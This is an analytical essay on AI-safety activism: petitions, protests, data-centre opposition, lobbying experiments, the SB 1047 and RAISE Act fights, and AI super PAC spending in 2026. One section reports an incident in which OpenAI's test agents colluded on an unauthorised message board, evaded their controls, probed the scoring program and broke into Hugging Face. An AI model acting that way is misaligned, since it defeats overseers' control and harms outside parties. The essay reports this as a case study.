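Far more people have signed letters and statements about AI than have marched. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures. The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence started with several hundred prominent signatories, and the total passed 100,000 signatures by the end of the year.

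These are worldwide totals, and signing takes about a minute. The freeze campaign's petition had between two and five signatures for every person who marched in New York. The superintelligence statement has at least 100 signatures for every person at the largest AI march, even by TASS's count. Some of this gap exists because a signatory in Brazil can't easily get to Downing Street. But it also suggests that the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many people an organiser could gather in one place.

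Some petitions target influential people rather than the general public. PauseAI UK got 63 British politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and 150 professors signed a petition by PauseAI Germany. The public can take cues from these elites, but their signatures don't show that ordinary citizens have mobilised.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Coxon resignation

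Two events in 2026 gave campaigners new examples to cite. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Nobody died, but the agents had evaded OpenAI's controls and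 harmed an outside company.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that he left before he had a full right to his shares in the company. Giving up money makes his warning more credible because it shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The Guardian reported these numbers in October 2026, in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary on srednja.hr, credits them to the Guardian. The Guardian got the numbers from PauseAI, and nobody outside the group appears to have checked them.

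The article also describes a fourfold rise in sign-ups over August and September, but one exceptional week could account for most of it. Seven weeks at 100 sign-ups and one at 681 average about 173 a week, roughly three and a half times the earlier rate of 50. So the rise doesn't show that recruitment stayed high after the news had passed.

It is also hard to tell how many of the 681 Coxon recruited. PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin that week, which gave anyone alarmed a reason to sign up. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction appeared around the same time, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links the estimate to a Downing Street protest that Miller connected with Coxon. Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down on 12 September. People may also have needed both the attack and the resignation before they took the danger seriously.

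Somewhat surprisingly, a resignation coincided with many more sign-ups than an actual attack by AI agents did. Coxon's warning was one sentence from one person, while the attack was technical, its details took six weeks to come out, and its victim was a company that most people had never heard of. These are plausible explanations, but there is no direct evidence for any of them.

People who sign up to volunteer are also only stating an intention. In the survey about AI and jobs, only one in fifteen of those willing to sign a petition did so. If the new volunteers followed through at the same rate, the record week would have produced about 45 active volunteers. Foot reports that "tens of thousands" signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign that month. He doesn't explain what they signed up to, but it was probably less demanding than volunteering, and no more than about 1,000 people came to the march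 in November.

### Do events recruit more people than campaigns?

PauseAI UK's leaders think progress in AI brings in more people than persuasion does. Miller imagines that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve. As AI improves, the evidence passes more people's thresholds. The group therefore leaves most persuasion to others and focuses on giving worried people something to do.

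This model predicts growth that is rapid at first but must then slow. Suppose the evidence starts three standard deviations (a measure of how much people's thresholds differ) below the average threshold, where it convinces 0.13% of people. Raising it by one standard deviation convinces 2.3%, seventeen times as many. The next increase of that size multiplies the total by seven, to 16%, and the one after by three, to 50%. Campaigners who assume the total will keep multiplying by seventeen would expect far too many recruits.

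Around 60% of people in several polls were already concerned about losing control of AI, while PauseAI UK had about 100 reliable volunteers. Most worried people evidently need more than worry to make them act. Progress in AI does not seem to be enough either. Miller says that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising a protest, and that the February 2025 protest was small because he was busy.

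The October walkout is further evidence that public alarm alone doesn't draw a large crowd to a protest. Six weeks after Coxon's warning, about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, compared with more than 200 at the July march. The comparison isn't fair to Irreplaceable, which had existed only since August, had supporters spread over 50 places, and held the walkout on a Tuesday, when many people were at work. But if September's surge in concern had been enough to bring people out, the crowd should still have been larger.

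Events probably cause most of the sudden jumps in recruitment, and organisers probably determine how much of the new interest turns into action, though the evidence is thin. PauseAI UK could protest within days of Coxon's warning because it already had volunteers. One of them was Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to work against AI risk. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how she helped to organise the emergency protest.

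### What new recruits end up demanding

A campaign can also decide what newly alarmed people ask for. The Guardian article describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who became frightened of catastrophic AI risk after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's warning. She joined Pull the Plug and was soon filming while fellow members disrupted a dinner at a London hotel and shouted slogans against the chip maker Nvidia and the surveillance company Palantir.

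Pull The Plug's *About Us* calls for binding citizens' assemblies on AI and says the group is neither against technology nor anti-AI. Its sign-up page for a London march on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. Emma had joined the group because she feared a danger that is not its main focus. An assembly might well choose strict rules for frontier AI, or it might prefer to protect artists and the environment.

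PauseAI tries to prevent this by putting its demand in its name. Miller expects the name to attract people who are worried about future AI and to make the message harder to water down. After a disaster, PauseAI UK would have volunteers contact every major British newspaper so that articles about the disaster mentioned a global pause. Campaigners who prepared like this could influence what the public demands even if they had done nothing to cause the alarm, but a better-known politician with a simpler proposal could still win public support first.

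### Neighbours of data centres

People who live near a planned data centre have a direct stake in it, since it might raise their bills, use their water or spoil their view, and they have organised on a much larger scale. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, had counted 142 groups opposing data centres in 24 American states by the spring of 2025. It estimated that $64 billion worth of projects had stalled amid local opposition, and that developers had abandoned $18 billion of these and postponed the rest. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, paused new data centres for a year after residents fought a proposed one.

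These figures predate the surge of opposition that made data centres an issue in the 2026 elections, so they are probably far too low now. They may also overstate opponents' influence, because a developer can postpone a project for lack of electricity or money. Still, residents can name particular data centres that they helped to stop, whereas no march has demonstrably stopped a company from training a model.

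Britain has seen similar growth. Companies plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland, where the supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, has grown from 400 to 4,000. The charity's director told the Guardian that supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests. This takes much more effort than signing a petition, though she didn't say how many of the 4,000 do it.

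Opponents of data centres have other advantages besides a direct stake in the outcome. A council can refuse permission, so residents know whom to persuade and when the vote will take place. Suppose a data centre would take $10,000 off the value of a house, and one more objector at the hearing has a 1 in 200 chance of changing the result. The owner can expect to gain $50 from attending, which is worth two and a half hours of their time at $20 an hour. If the same $10,000 depended on a national bill, and the owner's letter had a 1 in 10 million chance of getting it passed, the expected gain would be a tenth of a cent.

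The stake is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chance of changing the outcome. Neighbours may also know each other already, and established groups such as the Scottish charity can recruit them, whereas PauseAI has to build most of its network from strangers. *Unplug AI Week of Action*, an appeal for protests in New York in September 2026, links data centres to energy bills, pollution and the climate, so it could also draw on the city's environmental groups.

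Some evidence suggests that a direct stake is not necessary. Environmental damage was the best theme in Social Change Lab's trial with British adults, presumably few of whom lived beside a planned data centre. To separate the effect of having a stake from that of being able to speak at a hearing, researchers could compare residents just inside and just outside the area a data centre would affect, giving both groups the same opportunity to speak. If those outside were nearly as likely to attend, AI safety campaigners would have less reason to worry about their supporters' lack of a direct stake and more reason to look for decisions that a local crowd can influence.

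### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

A few people have gone much further than marching. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the approach of Stop AI, a small American group, with that of Extinction Rebellion. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and the Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. On 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Workers who protest against Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military more or less accept that they will lose their jobs, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, but their cause has little to do with frontier AI risk.

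Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent activists consider the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Free-riding could explain part of it. Some activists also think drastic tactics would fail. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that disruption is "extremely counterproductive", because AI companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. Pull the Plug disagrees, and one member's outburst at an AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram. The likes show that people noticed her, but not whether she persuaded them or put them off.

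There has also been violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and two days later there was a shooting at the house (Naughton, 2026, *Tech bros, beware*). The same month someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. The man arrested over the petrol bomb had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

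Critics in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) argued that talk of an apocalypse can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism against technology, replied in the same article that people too easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Neither side had much evidence, because a handful of attacks can't show whether a movement's rhetoric caused them or whether its marches gave other angry people a peaceful outlet.

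### Is the movement manufactured?

Some opponents think wealthy backers created the protests. Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog about a small September march in San Francisco. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, has described efforts to warn people about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

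The claim about money is partly true. Pull the Plug's organisers told the Guardian that an anonymous person in the AI industry supports the group, and the newspaper reported that tech insiders fund several similar campaigns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Pull the Plug publicly lists only memberships, foundations and individual contributions as its sources of income. That may be accurate, but the group objects to the tech industry's undemocratic power over AI, so it is awkward that its supporters can't find out who in the industry is funding it.

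Paying organisers is different from paying a crowd, however, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that anyone paid the marchers. PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, and in early 2026 it had no guaranteed funding beyond June. By comparison, Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had declared more than $75 million. The low turnout at the marches also suggests that rich backers were not paying to fake a mass movement.

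Outside funding is also normal for the kind of movement McCarthy and Zald described, in which people who don't stand to gain directly supply the resources. But an AI worker might pay for protests out of sincere fear or because a pause would hurt a competitor, and the public can't judge the motives of an anonymous donor. Opponents can use that doubt to persuade lawmakers to take the protesters less seriously. Pull the Plug could remove much of the doubt by naming the donor, though the donor might then lose their job in the industry.

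## What lawmakers do when citizens mobilise

Campaigns change the law only if lawmakers respond to them. It is hard to tell whether lawmakers do, because campaigns tend to contact those they expect to win over, many of whom would have voted the campaign's way anyway. A few researchers have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which lawmakers hear from citizens. None of the experiments described here was about AI. For AI bills, the only evidence comes from tracing each decision and examining who pressed for it.

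### Emails and phone calls to state legislators

For a study published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with New Hampshire groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Their supporters emailed randomly selected state legislators about a bill. The legislators who got emails, about three each, were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who got none, according to the review essay *Writing Your Representatives*.

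A New Hampshire legislator has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails meant that about one in every thousand had written. The same share would be about 760 messages in a US House district of about 760,000 people, and about 105 in a British constituency of about 105,000. Nobody knows whether the effect scales in this way.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) repeated the test with phone calls in Michigan, on a bill that would have required every school district to have a policy against bullying. A consulting firm called voters, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault by older students, and offered to connect them to their legislator on the spot. The study randomly assigned legislators to get either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Those assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final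 vote.

Michigan has 148 legislators. If the four groups were equal in size, about 111 legislators were due to get calls, and a 12-point effect amounts to about 13 extra votes. Only 37 would have been in the comparison group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Most of the callers had probably not thought about the bill before the campaign phoned them. Under the theory that legislators treat turnout as information, legislators who knew this should have discounted the calls, so perhaps they didn't know. They also had few other signs of what voters wanted, because hardly anyone else was campaigning on the issue.

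The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. He also warns that bullying got little news coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it, and he expects smaller effects on prominent, polarising issues. This is fairly good news for campaigners on frontier AI, which few voters consider a high priority and which has only begun to divide the parties. They also have a reason to act soon, because calls may have less effect if the issue becomes more prominent and polarised.

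### Would more messages help?

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. The median estimate is 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. One message to Congress would then have about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of being decisive, more than four times the 1 in 10 million chance in the earlier letter-writer example. The essay's median estimate of the cost of changing one vote in Congress, including the writers' time, is $58 million.

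The estimate assumes that each message contributes equally, and the Michigan result casts doubt on that. Twelve points is about half a point per call when divided among 22 calls, but less than a fifth of a point when divided among 65. The first few calls may have produced the whole effect. Congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and by the essay's guess they now get about 3,000, so a letter about AI is never the first letter of the week. It could still be the first that a representative has seen about losing control of AI, and perhaps that is what counts, but the experiments can't show whether it is.

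Large volumes of messages may even hurt a campaign. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that email has made messages so easy to send that legislators can no longer learn much from their number, and so rely mainly on whether they trust the sender. In a survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to high-salience issues and a negative effect on low-salience ones. This seems to contradict Bergan's experiments, though legislators may not know, or may not admit, what sways them. Both findings could also be true if a few emails from neighbours impress legislators but thousands of identical ones annoy them.

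Senior congressional staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation said they gave the most weight to in-person visits, then to individual messages, and much less to form letters. Staff had an obvious reason to flatter constituents by overstating their influence, but no obvious reason to rank one kind of message above another. Their ranking fits the theory that messages give a lawmaker less information when they are easy to send.

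Later experiments that gave lawmakers information in other ways have mostly failed to influence them. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to look at polling data about their own constituents. Only 11% did, and they became no more accurate about their constituents' opinions. *Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four experiments in which lobbyists gave policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators in two states. The lobbyists had no detectable effect on the positions legislators took in public. The same expertise had an effect when a legislative staffer provided it, so the legislators seem to have distrusted the lobbyists.

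Neither study tested messages from constituents, so neither is a failed replication of Bergan's work. But they make it risky to assume that lawmakers will act on any information they receive. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. However, he did not assign the contacts at random, and people may write more often about bills that are already gaining support.

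### What a protest changes

Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) randomly assigned Belgian national and regional politicians to watch different versions of a television news item about a demonstration. The versions differed in how many people marched, whether they agreed with each other, how committed they seemed and how respectably they behaved. Size and agreement mattered most. Politicians who saw a large or united protest considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more inclined to act.

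These results describe what politicians said they intended to do, and their existing views still mattered a great deal. The AI marches of 2026 were small and mixed several causes, so they were weak on size and unity, the two features that mattered most.

Andreas Madestam and three colleagues (2013) used rainfall to study how rallies affect real votes. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States, and rain kept people away from some of them. The researchers compared counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain with counties that usually had the same chance of rain on that date but stayed dry. Because chance determined which counties got rain, later political differences between the two groups should be due to the size of the rallies.

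"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" compares places where it rained on the day of the April 2009 Tea Party rallies with places that stayed dry, where more people turned out. The dry places had a stronger local movement afterwards and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, several for each extra protester. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. The paper concludes that the rallies changed people's opinions as well as revealing them.

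The method fails if rain affected politics in some other way, and Jonathan Mellon has since catalogued 194 variables that studies have linked to the weather. But rain on one April day is unlikely to have changed an election 19 months later through most of them. Rain falling on whole regions at once is a more serious worry, because hundreds of counties may provide only a few dozen independent comparisons.

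The Tea Party also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. At least 400,000 people attended its rallies on that one day, cable television promoted them, and the movement could work through a party already trying to regain power. Most protest movements achieve less. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons (2024) examined 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. The protests briefly raised online interest, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd shifted opinions and votes. The estimated effects of the other movements on opinions and votes were close to zero and fairly precise.

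Protests can also turn voters against the protesters' cause. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. Using rainfall again, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans. This result supports campaigners who keep their distance from violence, although the unrest of 1968 was far larger than the attacks by a few people on the homes of an AI executive and a councillor.

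### The veto of SB 1047

Records of what influenced lawmakers on AI bills are poor. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't check how many letters a senator received. Federal lobbying reports cover paid lobbyists but not the constituents they mobilise. Officials and companies sign public letters, so their part in a decision is much easier to see.

SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models, had organised supporters outside the industry, including Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, then a San Francisco congresswoman. Anthropic asked for changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted many of them in August 2024, including one that limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then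 said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. Critics suspected that he was protecting an industry his state depends on. Whatever his reasons, public support for the bill did not outweigh them.

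The legislators' votes are weak evidence that public pressure influenced them, because those who expected a veto could please supporters without being held responsible for the bill's effects. Committee reports list the organisations that took a side, but California's public records law exempts letters to the governor, so nobody outside his office can count the citizens who wrote to him.

Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. It required large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but dropped the earlier bill's outside audits. Between the two bills, an expert group that Newsom had appointed recommended this kind of transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new text. There were no large marches for it. The bill and its critics' positions had visibly changed, which suggests that the negotiations mattered more than any growth in public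 pressure.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, the most lopsided victory that opponents of deregulation can claim. Campaigners had asked for the removal. PauseAI's American branch, for example, urged its newsletter readers to act against the ban.

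Many powerful people also opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators signed letters against it. All of these officials stood to lose power if it passed. Unions and child safety groups objected as well. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the amendment to remove the ban, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, who benefit from a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices.

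The final vote count also makes the opposition look larger than it was. Blackburn had agreed a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, and then withdrew her support. After that the ban was lost, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The main question is why Blackburn changed her mind, and she had heard from governors, musicians, activists and constituents at the same time. No senator seems to have published how many calls they received. Citizens' messages may have helped, but Republican officials could well have defeated the ban without them.

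Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn but failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A campaign therefore has to be able to mobilise people again when the same proposal returns in another bill.

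### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then spent months negotiating changes, while technology companies and investors pressed her to weaken or veto it.

In December more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill without changes. Some had lost children and blamed chatbots or social media. She signed it that month, but only on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It is unclear whether she would have weakened it further without their letter.

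For each bill that reaches the governor, New York keeps a "bill jacket", a file that can include letters from organisations and private citizens. Researchers could use these files to compare how many citizens wrote about the RAISE Act with how many wrote about other bills that year, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

### ControlAI's letters to lawmakers

ControlAI's campaign comes closest to a sustained test of how lawmakers respond to constituents' letters about the risk of human extinction from AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their names are on a public list, so this is observed behaviour, unlike a private assurance of concern.

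But ControlAI's staff also met lawmakers in person. One staff member wrote in May 2025 that the group had briefed more than 70 and that about a third had gone on to support its campaign. A parliamentarian who received both letters and a briefing can't easily say which persuaded her. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so any peers on the list must have been influenced more by the briefing or a colleague's example than by letters.

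Supporting a statement is also much easier than passing a law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, ControlAI's standard letter to American lawmakers raises the risk of extinction in general and doesn't mention any particular bill. That may be a sensible way to introduce the subject, but it means there is no vote by which to judge the letter's effect.

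ControlAI could test whether the letters lead more MPs to sign by advertising its form in 325 randomly chosen British constituencies and leaving the other 325 alone for a year. If about 10% of MPs would have signed anyway, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 5 percentage points between the two groups. An effect as large as those in New Hampshire or Michigan would be easy to detect. Mass email campaigns can collaborate with researchers, as People's Vote, a British campaign against Brexit, did in an experiment described in an LSE publication. That experiment tested how to get supporters to write to lawmakers, but not how lawmakers responded.

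### Money in the 2026 elections

Elections give citizens another way to pressure lawmakers, and in 2026 both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on them. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that its network received $125 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stricter rules, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic.

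The table's totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published a few days after the election, when some races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
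| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, and the two networks fought hardest over him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". Yet the network supporting him spent almost twice as much on the race as the network opposing him, and about a quarter of its own total for the election. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, also supported Lasher, as Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* reported. The result therefore can't show that voters rejected the RAISE Act, or that $8 million bought the seat.

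The attack on Bores may have worked better as a warning to other politicians. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute in New York, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers may be afraid of angering an industry that will presumably spend again. But the attack also provoked opposition, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. This is one of the clearer cases of mobilisation in this story, because the employees put pressure on a particular person and he changed a particular decision. However, they are a small group with unusual influence over their president, which most citizens don't have.

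### Advertisements that left out AI

The content of the networks' advertisements suggests that the networks didn't think AI moved voters. The Texas Tribune found in the spring that most of their advertisements made no explicit mention of AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the election and found that the advertisements often left it out altogether.

Leading the Future paid for an advertisement that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior", and for another that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for fighting back against MAGA. The closest Gober's first television advertisement came to mentioning AI was a line about American technology investment and beating China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First's committees similarly ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

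Leading the Future had good reason to stay silent about AI, since most voters distrust it and would not have warmed to a candidate whom the industry supported. Public First's silence is more informative, because most voters agreed with its position and it had every reason to mention AI if its consultants thought that would win votes. They apparently thought that stressing loyalty or opposition to Trump would win more, at least in party primaries. This fits the surveys in which voters favour AI regulation but rank other issues far higher.

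Some advertisements did address AI, including the first one against Bores. Later ones attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the immigration authorities, although a co-founder of Palantir was among Leading the Future's backers. Neither Koltai nor The Texas Tribune gives the share of advertisements that mentioned AI, so it is unclear whether the subject became more common as the election approached.

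### The results of 3 November

Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom were in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went on contested races in the general election, according to Sledge's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A group that backs candidates who would win anyway can have a high success rate, and may earn some lawmakers' gratitude, without changing any results.

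Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says that most of the competitive candidates the network backed lost. Its biggest loss was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Committees linked to the network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the source, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

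Brad Carson, who helps to run Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, including in races where AI hardly came up. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned for better protection of children online and phone-free schools, which are different issues from safety tests for frontier models. Nobody seems to have shown yet that Republicans with close ties to the industry did worse than similar Republicans without them, which would be necessary to credit her victory to AI as an issue.

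Legislators who worked on AI laws had mixed election results. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law and made that record central to his campaign. Bores did not reach the general election. Sponsoring such a law evidently doesn't end a career, even with a well-funded opponent, which could matter to state legislators deciding whether to write one.

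Citizens had a more direct say in 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, though those votes put no limits on the models.

Some winning candidates have already distanced themselves from the people who paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. He works for a progressive group that would like this to be true, but the two politicians' statements fit his prediction. Neither politician has yet had to vote on a frontier AI bill.

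Even a Congress that fears its voters would find it hard to pass a national AI safety law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws also need 60 votes in the Senate. They put their 2025 proposal in a budget bill partly because budget bills need only a simple majority. For the next two years, voters who write to Congress about AI probably have a better chance of protecting California's and New York's laws than of getting a national one.
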